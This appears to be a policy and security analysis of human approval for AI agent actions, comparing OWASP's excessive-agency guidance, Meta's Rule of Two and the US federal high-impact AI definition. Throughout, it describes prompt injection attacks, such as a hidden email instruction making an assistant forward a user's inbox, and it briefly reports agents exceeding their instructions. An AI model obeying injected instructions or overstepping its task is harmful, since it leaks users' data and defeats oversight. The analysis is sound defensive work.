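Anthropic and OpenAI have both given most approvals to another model. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, far more than the testers did. It did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, missing 17%. In a separate prompt injection test, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the check on. But attacks on the company's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it, so most of the protection came from the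 models themselves. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that frequent approval requests push users towards unrestricted access, but caution that OpenAI's automated reviewer does not guarantee security either.

The agencies let only designers and operators decide which actions a person reviews. A designer who programs the payment system to hold every transfer for approval plainly complies. It is unclear whether the agencies would also accept a reviewing model that follows a designer's written instructions, because the designer has set the policy but the model still decides whether a particular action falls under it.

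For high-stakes actions, the agencies want approval from both agents and a person, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of how much a tired reviewer adds to an automated check. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, so using both would have missed 110.

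Yan found no sign that reviewers do better when they see fewer requests. For a second group of 44 participants, a model filtered the requests from 18 to 10, keeping all seven that went beyond the user's instructions. This group blocked 53.9% of those seven, compared with 59.6% in the group that saw all 18. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a full working day. But it suggests that people approve some unwanted actions for reasons other than fatigue.

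Yan let a third group of 35 people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions, although the few "never" rules blocked all 31 they covered. The comparison with the other groups is imperfect because Yan assigned later recruits only to this one.

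Those bans worked perfectly because Yan had checked each action's category in advance. When a language model had to categorise unfamiliar tools, a simulated "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. An organisation that removes a tool from the agent doesn't depend on a model to classify it correctly.

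## Judging permissions: OWASP's excessive agency and Meta's Rule of Two

Organisations can use two methods to decide which tools are too dangerous for an agent to keep. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose volunteers write free security guidance, compares each of the agent's abilities with what the task needs. Meta looks at which abilities the agent has at the same time. Neither method relies much on estimating the size of the harm, so two reviewers should find it easier to agree.

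### Three ways to have too much

OWASP publishes a ranked list of the ten most serious security risks for applications that use language models. According to Andrea Pomaranski, an engineer at the security vendor ThreatLocker, excessive agency entered the list in eighth place in the 2023–24 edition and rose to sixth in 2025.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever caused that output. An agent that deletes a folder because it misunderstood a vague request has the same vulnerability as one that deletes a folder because of a prompt injection. OWASP traces the vulnerability to one or more of three root causes.

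Excessive functionality means that an agent's tools can do things its task does not require. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents might choose a ready-made tool that can also change and delete them. It also occurs when a developer tries out a tool, switches to a better one and forgets to disconnect the original.

OWASP uses "permissions" narrowly here, to mean what the systems behind a tool, such as a database or mail server, let the tool do. Permissions are excessive when the tool doesn't need them. For example, a tool that only needs to read a database might log in with an account that can also add, change and delete records. A tool for opening one user's documents might use an account that can open everybody's.

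Excessive autonomy means the system takes high-impact actions without an independent check. OWASP's example is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

### The mailbox example

OWASP illustrates all three causes with a personal assistant that summarises incoming email. The assistant needs to read messages, but the plugin the developer chose can also send them. A hidden instruction in an email then makes the assistant forward sensitive information to the attacker. OWASP offers three fixes, which the developer can use separately or together.

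| Fix | Cause it removes | What happens when the injection works |
|---|---|---|
| Use a plugin that can only read mail | Excessive functionality | The model has no tool for sending |
| Connect to the mail service with read-only access | Excessive permissions | The model tries to send, and the mail service refuses |
| Make the user review each draft and press "send" | Excessive autonomy | The stolen information waits in a draft |

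The read-only plugin works until somebody replaces it or an update adds new functions. Read-only access would still block sending after such a change, so both are worth having. Manual review is weaker here because it leaves the assistant able to send messages, which it never needed to do, and relies on the user to stop the theft. Someone who asked only for a summary would probably notice an unexpected draft. But if the assistant drafted forty replies a day, the user might miss a few stolen lines in one of them, given how many dangerous requests people approved in Anthropic's and Yan's experiments.

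OWASP also suggests limiting how fast the assistant can send mail, which would reduce the damage without preventing the attack. A limit of five messages an hour would stop the assistant from sending spam to the user's whole address book. It would do less against data theft, because a single email can contain the text of hundreds of others.

OWASP also recommends carrying out each action with the rights of the user who requested it. Like the ownership check in David C's bank example, this keeps one employee's agent out of a colleague's files but does not prevent the mailbox attack. David C's stricter rule on privileges would prevent it, because a stranger has no right to forward the user's mail.

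### When nothing is excessive

Suppose the company changes the assistant's job from summarising mail to answering it. The assistant now needs to read and send messages, so neither its functions nor its permissions are excessive, but the same injection can still make it forward the inbox.

An ability can also be excessive but harmless. OWASP describes an agent that recommends products and should be able to read only the product table in a shop's database. If it could also read a table of the shop's opening hours, that access would be excessive, but an attacker would gain nothing from it.

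Two competent reviewers with the same written description of a task should usually agree about whether it needs a particular tool. But the developer writes that description, so, as with the ETSI standard, a company can justify a dangerous permission by adding a function that needs it to the product.

Only the test for excessive autonomy directly involves severity, and it depends on the term "high-impact actions", which OWASP does not define. OWASP's examples are deleting a user's documents and posting on social media on a user's behalf. In the mailbox example, OWASP also recommends that the user approve every email. Reviewers could disagree about whether the term covers every deletion and outgoing message, including deleting a document that stays in the recycle bin for a month or replying to a colleague about lunch.

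Other guidance for developers gives longer lists. *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, on Google's Android Developers site, requires user approval for risky actions such as deleting data, making in-app purchases, sending messages and changing critical settings. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from the security-testing firm Citadelo, lists sending, deleting, paying, deploying code and changing permissions. The cloud provider AWS considers agents carrying out "high-risk writes, deletes, and financial actions" without review a sign of immaturity.

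All three lists include deletion and some form of payment, but applying them to an agent that accepts meeting invitations would give different results. Accepting an invitation sends a message, so Google's and Citadelo's lists, read literally, would require approval. Under AWS's wording, the reviewer would first have to decide whether accepting is a high-risk write.

A list of action types is easier to apply than the phrase "high-impact", but it ignores scale. Deleting one old draft and deleting a customer database fall under the same type. Requiring approval for every deletion would interrupt users constantly, but a developer who exempts small deletions has to decide what counts as small.

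OWASP is clearer about where to put the check. It says that systems outside the model should check every request against a security policy and decide whether to allow it, rather than leaving that decision to the model. User approval can also be built into the tool itself. For example, a social media tool would hold each post until the user approves it.

### What OWASP added for agents

OWASP released a new edition of its list in early August 2026. Excessive agency rose to third place, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Citadelo reports that the root causes are the same and that the recommended measures have changed little.

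The ranking method has changed more. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells application-security software, reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public records and found enough detail to classify 6,639. The incidents made up a quarter of the ranking's weight, and a vote by practitioners made up the rest.

Prompt injection ranks first because of the vote. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting injection so hard that few clear cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely used injection or if victims failed to notice it. Whatever the explanation, the rankings indicate which risks deserve attention but don't define how much harm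 is too much.

OWASP now advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model, and to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when one does, though a reviewer still has to decide what is important.

Limiting what the agent can reach can reduce that burden. Dave Hayes, a vice president at the login-software company FusionAuth, told ReversingLabs that confining an agent to one record instead of a whole database turns "a breach into a log entry". In the same article, Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to restricting agents for safety. He argues that a system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that developers should focus on detecting failures quickly and learning from them. His approach makes sense for mistakes that software can reverse, such as a changed setting, but it does not help much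 after an agent has forwarded an inbox.

OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications deals more directly with dangerous tools that an agent needs. OWASP (2025) released it in December 2025 and highlighted tool misuse as a main threat. Invicti explains that the older list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor that can use tools and retain information between sessions.

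*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, illustrates tool misuse with an invoice-processing agent that an attacker tricks into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider. The agent may need email to question suppliers about their bills, so removing the tool could make the agent useless. Palo Alto Networks recommends authorising "every high-impact tool action", which again requires somebody to decide which actions qualify.

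The agentic list also introduces the principle of least agency, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving agents only the autonomy they need for "safe, bounded tasks". The login-software company Auth0 explains that, unlike least privilege, least agency also governs how freely an agent can use its access without checking with someone.

The word "safe" could make this principle stricter than the test for excessive agency. If paying invoices is not a safe task, an agent's need to make payments doesn't justify letting it make them unsupervised. To apply the principle, reviewers have to agree on which tasks are safe, a question much like the Five Eyes question of which tasks are low-risk.

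In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard extends OWASP's guidance towards enforcing controls while an agent runs. Such enforcement could make it harder for an injected agent to evade a company's rules, but the company would still have to choose those rules.

### Meta's rule

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from what an attacker needs. To steal data from an inbox, the attacker must get text into the model, have the agent reach the private messages, and then have it send them out. Meta concludes that an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

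- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. A new session starts with none of the text from the previous one. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously and needs, at a minimum, human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

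Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker, much as in OWASP's example. The developer can stop the attack by removing any one of the properties.

If Email-Bot reads only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, the spam never reaches the model. This protects well against strangers, but a friend could forward a malicious message or lose control of an email account. Cutting off access to private data would also work. Meta's example is a bot in a test environment, since an email assistant is of little use without access to the inbox. The remaining option is to let the bot send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

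Meta gives three more examples, each of which restricts a different property:

| Agent | What it needs | What Meta restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Web pages and the user's private information | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that trusted sources return |
| Web research assistant | Web pages and the ability to fill in forms and contact any site | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's saved logins, and the agent gets little private information beyond the request |
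| Internal coding agent | Live company systems and the ability to change them | A filter checks who wrote each piece of data before the agent reads it |

The restriction on web addresses stops an attacker from making the travel assistant write private text into one. This is more practical than requiring approval for all outbound network traffic, as the Five Eyes guidance might if read literally.

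The coding agent's filter may be harder to get right. An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into an internal document could appear to have written the complaint. If the filter trusts everything that employees save, an injection in the complaint would reach an agent that can change live systems.

Meta also lets an agent switch between pairs of properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web and then lose its ability to communicate externally before opening internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because if the agent regained external communication later in the session, an injection from the web could make it send out what it had read. Meta mentions only disabling communication, but the agent would also have to lose the ability to change internal records, or it would still have all three properties.

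### How the rule differs from OWASP's test

A reviewer applying OWASP's test asks whether the task needs an ability. Meta's rule requires supervision for any agent with all three properties, even if its task needs them. The table compares the results of both for four assistants that run without human approval.

| Assistant | OWASP's excessive agency | Meta's Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises strangers' emails and cannot send | Nothing excessive | Two properties, so it can run alone |
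| Summarises strangers' emails and can also send | Excessive functionality | Three properties, so it needs supervision |
| Answers strangers' emails | Excessive autonomy, if sending is high-impact | Three properties, so it needs supervision |
| Answers public comments from a company's social media account | Excessive autonomy, since OWASP wants approval for posts | Two properties, or three if the account is a sensitive system |

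Meta's rule gives a clearer answer for the assistant that answers email, because a reviewer does not have to decide whether an email is high-impact. OWASP's guidance is clearer for the assistant that answers public comments, because posting is one of its examples. Under Meta's rule, reviewers could disagree about whether the company's account is sensitive. The account holds no secrets if everything on it is public, but an attacker who controlled it could announce a false profit warning.

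The methods work well together. A developer could first remove everything the task does not need and then count the remaining properties. Meta recommends something similar when it calls its rule a supplement to least privilege.

Meta says that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of security risks. This is true when ordinary software prevents the agent from having all three properties, but less true when the agent has all three and a person approves its actions. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without thinking. It also hopes that other AI agents will eventually supervise background jobs where human approval would be disruptive. Security would then depend on how often an attacker could fool the supervising agent, which is the kind of uncertainty the rule is supposed to avoid.

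### The lethal trifecta

Meta credits two earlier ideas for its Rule of Two, a similarly named policy from the Chromium browser project and programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned in June that an attacker can steal a user's data when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

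Willison's trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's rule is wider because it also counts access to sensitive systems and the ability to change state. Suppose an agent reads customers' emails and can cancel orders in a company's database, but has no way to send anything out. It lacks the full trifecta because an attacker could not use it to steal data. But an injected email could make the agent cancel every order, and under Meta's rule it has all three properties and needs supervision.

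The narrower version is easier to apply to data theft, because a reviewer only has to trace how private data could reach the attacker. It doesn't cover destructive actions, fraudulent payments or anything else an attacker can do without receiving data.

### Two properties can be enough

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), posted four days after Meta published the rule, describes a diagram of three overlapping circles, with the areas where two circles overlap labelled "Safe" and the centre labelled "Danger". Meta's own claim is more cautious: that the rule avoids the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection. Even that is open to dispute, because each pair of properties can cause serious harm in some settings.

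An agent that reads untrusted web pages and fills in forms might have no private data. An injection could still make it submit hundreds of false bookings to a small hotel. The hotel would be harmed, although it did not build the agent or agree to its use.

Under Meta's definition, a reviewer could call the hotel's booking system sensitive and count a third property. But that requires judging how much harm the agent could do, which counting properties was meant to make unnecessary. A reviewer who took "sensitive" to mean systems containing the company's own secrets would count only two.

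Untrusted input and private data can also be dangerous together, even if the agent can only display an answer. A doctor might ask an assistant to summarise a patient's records and a letter from outside the hospital. A hidden instruction in the letter could make the assistant leave out a penicillin allergy. The assistant would not have sent or changed anything, but the doctor may then prescribe penicillin. Meta says that its rule does not protect against "lower consequence outcomes" and gives misinformation in the agent's response as an example, but for a medical assistant, misinformation may be the worst outcome.

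An agent that can change sensitive systems but reads only trusted text is safer from prompt injection, but it can still wipe a live database by mistake. Meta says its rule does not fully protect against agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. OWASP's test covers such mistakes because it applies regardless of what caused the model's bad output.

Counting properties also gives the same result for agents that could do very different amounts of harm. An agent that reads strangers' invitations, sees one person's calendar and adds appointments to it has all three properties, as does one that reads strangers' emails and can empty a company's bank account. Meta's rule requires supervision for both, even though the calendar's owner could delete a false appointment in seconds.

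Neither Meta nor OWASP sets a level of harm above which an organisation should not use a model at all. An agent that read outside emails and could shut down a power station would comply with Meta's rule if a person approved each shutdown. A reviewer following the Five Eyes guidance would have good reason to reject the same agent, because running a power station is not a low-risk task.

### What reviewers still have to decide

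Even so, two reviewers are more likely to agree about Meta's properties than about whether a task is low-risk, because an engineer can test whether an agent can send email or change a file. It also matters less whether they assess the agent before or after adding safeguards. One reviewer might say that the travel assistant has three properties and needs human approval for bookings. Another might say that it has only two because a person approves the bookings. Both would require a person to approve bookings.

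They are more likely to disagree about which inputs are untrustworthy. A company's own wiki seems trustworthy if only employees can edit it, but less so if they often paste in text from customers. Whether data counts as private is also a matter of degree. Meta's research assistant has no access to the user's accounts, but the user might mention an illness or a planned purchase in the request, and the agent can contact any website. Meta tells users how the agent might share their data, which leaves them to decide what is too private to mention.

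Meta suggests that tools could eventually declare which of the three properties they give an agent. Software could then add up the properties and block an action or request approval when an agent has all three. Two companies using the same tools would get the same count, but only if the tools' developers agreed on what to declare. The developer of a customer-contacts tool might regard names and work telephone numbers as ordinary business information, while a company whose customers include women's refuges would consider them highly sensitive.

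## The US federal definition of high-impact AI

Under US federal policy, whether an AI system is high-impact depends on what its output leads to and whom that affects, whereas OWASP and Meta judge an agent mainly by what its tools can do. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, sets the policy. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum by OMB director Russell Vought (2025) dated 3 April 2025 and usually called M-25-21, requires agencies to apply seven safeguards to high-impact AI. It covers almost the whole executive branch, but not AI within national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to apply the safeguards.

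High-impact AI is AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six protected interests. The Five Eyes and OWASP guidance uses a different test for high-impact actions. An AI agent that deletes a critical record has taken a high-impact action under that guidance, but the federal agency using it may have had good reason not to class the agent's work as high-impact AI.

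### What counts as a principal basis

Vought wrote "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so an output can qualify without being the only reason for a decision. He did not define the phrase, but he added in a footnote that AI can be part of the process behind a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it. He said explicitly that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't avoid the label just by having an official sign off on the result.

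The most detailed interpretation comes from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) calls the test "functional, not formal" and says a reviewer should identify what actually justifies the decision. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, consulted OMB, but his views are not OMB rulings, and M-25-21 prevails if they conflict with it.

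According to Kupor, a tool's summary of whether a job applicant meets the minimum qualifications is usually not a principal basis for the decision if an official reads the application, makes the decision and justifies it from the application itself. If officials approve summaries without reading the applications, the summary is a principal basis, even if the formal procedure includes a review. He is stricter about scores. If nobody can trace a score to the agency's criteria and the applicant's answers, the use is probably high-impact even when an official certifies the result.

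The same software could therefore be high-impact in one office but not in another, depending on how carefully officials read its recommendations. A reviewer who saw only the written procedures might not notice the difference. Kupor wants officials to record their independent reasons, which helps, but an official who accepted a recommendation without scrutiny can still write a convincing reason afterwards.

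FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports a broader objection from Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who warns that a tool can have a large influence on an outcome and still not be labeled high-impact. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, says instead that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any AI in hiring as high-impact. Starr has a point about tools that only draft job advertisements. Anex-Ries's concern is harder to dismiss for summaries of applicants, because a summary can shape what an official notices in a long application, and the official's written reasons would not show it.

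### Effects and protected interests

The effect can be legal, material, binding or significant, but Vought defines none of those terms. Stopping somebody's disability payments clearly has both a legal and a material effect. "Significant" is the broadest of the four terms and leaves the most room for disagreement.

The effect must fall on at least one of these interests:

- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
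- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- their access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and information the government has marked as sensitive or classified

David C left open whether harm to outsiders counts, but under this list it does. An agency cannot ignore a citizen's lost benefits just because its own budget is unaffected. Reviewers will also probably agree more easily on the kind of harm than on its size. For example, they would agree that publishing an employee's telephone number affects privacy, but might disagree about whether the effect is significant.

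Ordinary financial loss is not on the list. If an attacker tricked an AI agent into paying a fake $50,000 invoice from an agency's travel budget, a reviewer could treat the case as high-impact only by arguing that the money was a strategic resource or that losing it harmed another listed interest.

Elsewhere in the memorandum, Vought summarises the definition as covering effects on "rights or safety", which leaves out strategic assets. The summary refers readers to the full definition, which should therefore take precedence. But an official who relied on the summary could fail to count the theft of sensitive files as a high-impact effect.

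### The presumed uses

Vought lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Five of them show how varied they are:

| Purpose | What the category covers |
|---|---|
| Moving robots, vehicles or industrial equipment | Movements that could cause significant injury to people |
| Government services and benefits | Applications for critical services, decisions about eligibility, and fraud detection, among others |
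| Federal employment | Hiring, pay, promotion, discipline and dismissal, among others |
| Limiting speech | Blocking, removing or hiding protected speech, or reducing its reach |
| Translation | Legally binding responses, or interactions that directly inform an agency's decision or action |

Whether a translation tool is presumed high-impact depends on how it is used. A tool that translates a leaflet about a national park would not normally qualify, but the presumption would apply if an immigration officer used the same tool to interview an asylum seeker, because a mistranslated answer could affect the decision.

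None of the 15 categories specifically covers email agents, payments or the deletion of records, but these uses can still be high-impact because the list is not exhaustive. OMB explained this approach in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its response to public comments on the previous policy. Some commenters wanted an exhaustive list, and others wanted tiers of risk like the EU's. OMB rejected an exhaustive list because agencies do too many different things and the risk depends heavily on context. It judged a definition with presumptions to be more streamlined than tiers.

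Vought presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for a decision or action in one of the 15 categories. An agency could therefore escape the presumption, and any need to explain why its tool is exempt, by arguing that the tool is not a principal basis. Kupor avoids this problem in hiring by presuming from the start that résumé screening is high-impact. Overcoming that presumption requires documented facts, which an auditor can at least check.

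### What the label requires

An official who concludes that a presumed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The chief AI officer must give OMB the explanation on request and can reverse the conclusion at any time. The agency must also publish a summary, unless law or policy prevents it. Vought does not require a written explanation for uses outside the 15 categories.

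If a use is high-impact, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce the risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment that covers the purpose, data, costs and possible effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review it, and the person accepting the risk must sign it.
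3. Monitor the AI for problems, including harm to its performance and security.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Human oversight does not always require human approval. Vought gives the example of an automated safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where waiting for a person would defeat its purpose. The agency must still decide who is accountable for the mechanism.

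The chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular AI application. The officer must first find, after a risk assessment of that application, that the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary.

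An official less senior than the one who grants waivers can determine in writing that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, which removes all seven requirements. An agency that finds the safeguards burdensome therefore has a reason to argue that the AI's output is not a "principal basis" for its decisions before it considers a waiver.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still apply the practices where practical, and people who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in or out when possible. Vought does not say how small or short a pilot must be. Limiting the number of users also does little to limit a theft, because an attacker who fools one employee's test agent could steal from an entire archive if the agent can read it.

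Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue the AI function. A use that complies can continue, and Kupor reminds agencies that a high-impact designation is "not a prohibition on adoption".

Vought does, however, tell agencies to stop using high-impact AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". David C gives similar advice about systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A strict reviewer could argue that nobody can properly mitigate the risk to an agent that reads outsiders' text, because prompt injection has no complete fix. Another could accept the agent once software prevents it from sending files, even though an attacker could still fool the model. The second reading fits better with Vought's instruction to keep safeguards proportionate to the anticipated risk. But he does not say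 how much risk may remain, so two officials could accept different levels.

### What M-25-21 replaced, and what followed it

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Shalanda Young issued in 2024 as President Biden's OMB director. M-24-10 required agencies to identify two kinds of AI, rights-impacting and safety-impacting. Mondaq's *OMB Issues New Guidance for the Federal Government's Use of AI* lists the move to a single high-impact category among the main changes. FedScoop reported in April 2025 that Vought kept a special process for managing potentially risky uses but renamed it.

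Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that Vought's list of uses presumed to be high-impact omits earlier entries on election infrastructure and on replicating a person's likeness without consent. An agency could still find such a use high-impact under the general definition, but the use is no longer presumed to be. Brookings also presents the public disclosure of waivers as new, although OMB had told commenters in 2024 that agencies would have to publish a summary of each waiver.

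OMB does not appear to have amended the definition since. The White House's memoranda page still listed M-25-21 in July 2026, and no later memo listed there had a title indicating an amendment or replacement. Kupor applied the memo as current policy in August.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, adds related requirements for buying language models. Its two principles are "truth-seeking", which means prioritizing factual accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality". The Department of Defense is now writing both into its contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. A model whose answers satisfy both principles could still obey an instruction hidden in an email.

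National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) reports that an executive order of 29 September requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official communications. Agencies do not have to reissue older documents. The president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term, and that definition could eventually affect which systems federal AI rules cover.

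### How well the definition fits prompt injection

Vought includes adversarial manipulation, such as deliberately causing AI to misclassify an input, among the sources of AI risk. But he leaves out risks to the privacy, security and confidentiality of data used as inputs to a model. The policy therefore covers prompt injections that manipulate a model's output much better than those that expose its input data.

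A job applicant could hide text in a résumé telling the screening tool to report that he holds a required licence. If the attack works, an unqualified person may reach the interview. This is close to Vought's example and affects a hiring decision, which is one of the uses presumed to be high-impact. An official who checked the licence against the application, as Kupor recommends, could catch the false report. However, Kupor asks for particular care with recommendations against an applicant. That protects honest candidates from a tool's mistakes, but an attacker would normally want a favourable recommendation.

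Suppose a stranger's email makes an agent send out private messages from the mailbox. Vought's exclusion seems to apply, because the messages were inputs to the model and the harm is a loss of confidentiality.

Leaving such leaks to other policies has a reasonable explanation. In 2024 OMB said its AI guidance was mainly about how agencies use AI in particular contexts, not about security controls that apply broadly. Vought's M-25-21 likewise leaves general questions about information systems to other policies, including the separate authorisation a system needs before it can operate, and it covers only the functions that rely on AI, not the whole system around them. An agent's access to a mailbox may be a setting in that wider system, so the AI reviewers and the security reviewers would need to share their findings.

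None of the seven minimum practices specifically requires a prompt injection test. A careful agency could include one in its pre-deployment testing. Vought lets agencies that cannot inspect a model test it by sending queries and observing the outputs, which is enough access to test it with malicious emails. Another agency could test only ordinary correspondence and accurately report that it had tested the system. The inventory form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) would not show the difference, because it has questions about testing, security monitoring and fail-safes for deployed high-impact uses, but none about whether anyone tried to attack the system.

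### Would an email agent qualify?

An agency might use an email agent that answers questions from the public, can search a folder containing files marked as sensitive, and sends replies without human approval. An attacker who injects instructions into an email could make the agent send those files to an outsider.

The best argument for calling this high-impact AI relies on the word "actions". The agent's output includes a command to send a message, and software carries out the command without anyone deciding whether to send it, so the output is at least a principal basis for the action. Losing the files could significantly affect strategic assets, which explicitly include information marked as sensitive, and perhaps people's privacy too. The agency doesn't have to wait for a leak to classify the AI as high-impact, because Vought describes high-impact AI as AI that "could have significant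 impacts when deployed" and tells agencies to consider an output's potential risks.

A reviewer who starts from the agent's purpose, which is to answer routine questions, could instead conclude that it is not high-impact. Vought asks for safeguards in proportion to the anticipated risk from the "intended use", and leaking files is not an intended use. "Principal basis" also sounds more like a reason an official weighs than a command software executes. The presumed categories concern an agency's decisions and actions, and the agency never decided to release anything. The exclusion for input data also supports this reading. OMB treats sorting incoming email and drafting documents as common uses that agencies can report in bulk.

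Some of these objections are weaker than they look. OMB does not permit bulk reporting of high-impact uses, so a common use can still qualify as high-impact. The exclusion for input data is in Vought's discussion of AI risk, not in his definition of high-impact AI, which expressly mentions marked information. That definition also includes actions as well as decisions. A leak by an agent acting alone could therefore qualify, though a sceptic might argue that the mention of marked information is meant for other cases, such as AI deciding which classified documents to release.

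On balance, the agent should qualify as high-impact. A competent reviewer could still defend the opposite conclusion, and M-25-21 would not require the agency to explain its conclusion in writing, because email is not a presumed high-impact use.

Small changes to the system could also change the answer. If the files were equally damaging but unmarked, the reviewer would need to show that they were strategic assets or that their release would harm another protected interest. If an employee had to approve every reply and independently checked each message and its attachments, Kupor's reasoning about hiring suggests that the agent's output would not be a principal basis for sending it. If the employee just clicked through the approvals, as most of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the output would still be the real basis for sending the reply.

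New permissions can also change whether a system is high-impact after deployment. An agency might begin with an assistant that only summarises public enquiries, reasonably decide that it is not high-impact, and later let it search internal files and send replies. Vought requires reassessment after significant modifications as part of the impact assessment, but the agency would not have completed an impact assessment for the original assistant. The chief AI officer can revisit the classification at any time, but Vought does not specifically require this when a system gains a new permission. Agencies could add that requirement to their own procedures.

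## How US agencies applied the high-impact definition

Federal agencies have used Vought's definition to sort thousands of their own AI systems. Each agency inventories its uses of AI every year and labels the ones it considers high-impact, and OMB combines the inventories. Dozens of agencies worked from the same memorandum, so the 2025 inventory gives some evidence of whether they interpreted it the same way.

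### What the inventory contains

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies labelled 445 high-impact. They gave another 110 a new label for uses that Vought presumes to be high-impact but the agency decided are not. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's data file, gives the same three totals, although the agencies in its table account for only 443 of the 445. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) also gives 3,611 and 445, but counts 56 agencies, while AI Analytics counts 41. A search of OMB's file for "high-impact" returns 555 uses because the label for the 110 also contains those words.

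The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 215 of the high-impact uses, almost half. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave a figure of 174 in February for tools in development or operation. OMB's total also includes pilots and retired uses, which may explain the difference. AI Analytics' counts for six large agencies show how widely the share varies:

| Agency | High-impact uses | All uses | Share |
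|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | 367 | 59% |
| Justice | 114 | 314 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 55 | 238 | 23% |
| Energy | 29 | 340 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 2 | 447 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 1 | 425 | 0.2% |

These differences may reflect how the agencies use AI rather than disagreement about the definition. VA treats patients, who could be injured if software misreads a scan, while NASA says most of its AI is still in research. Several cases in which officials judged the same tool twice are more revealing.

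### Why 16% became 12%

In 2024, agencies labelled 351 uses rights-impacting or safety-impacting, the two categories that high-impact AI replaced. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives a final total of 2,133 uses for that year, so the labelled share was about 16%, compared with 12% in 2025. The fall is smaller when measured from OMB's first release of the 2024 inventory, for which MeriTalk reported 227 labelled uses among just over 1,700, or about 13%.

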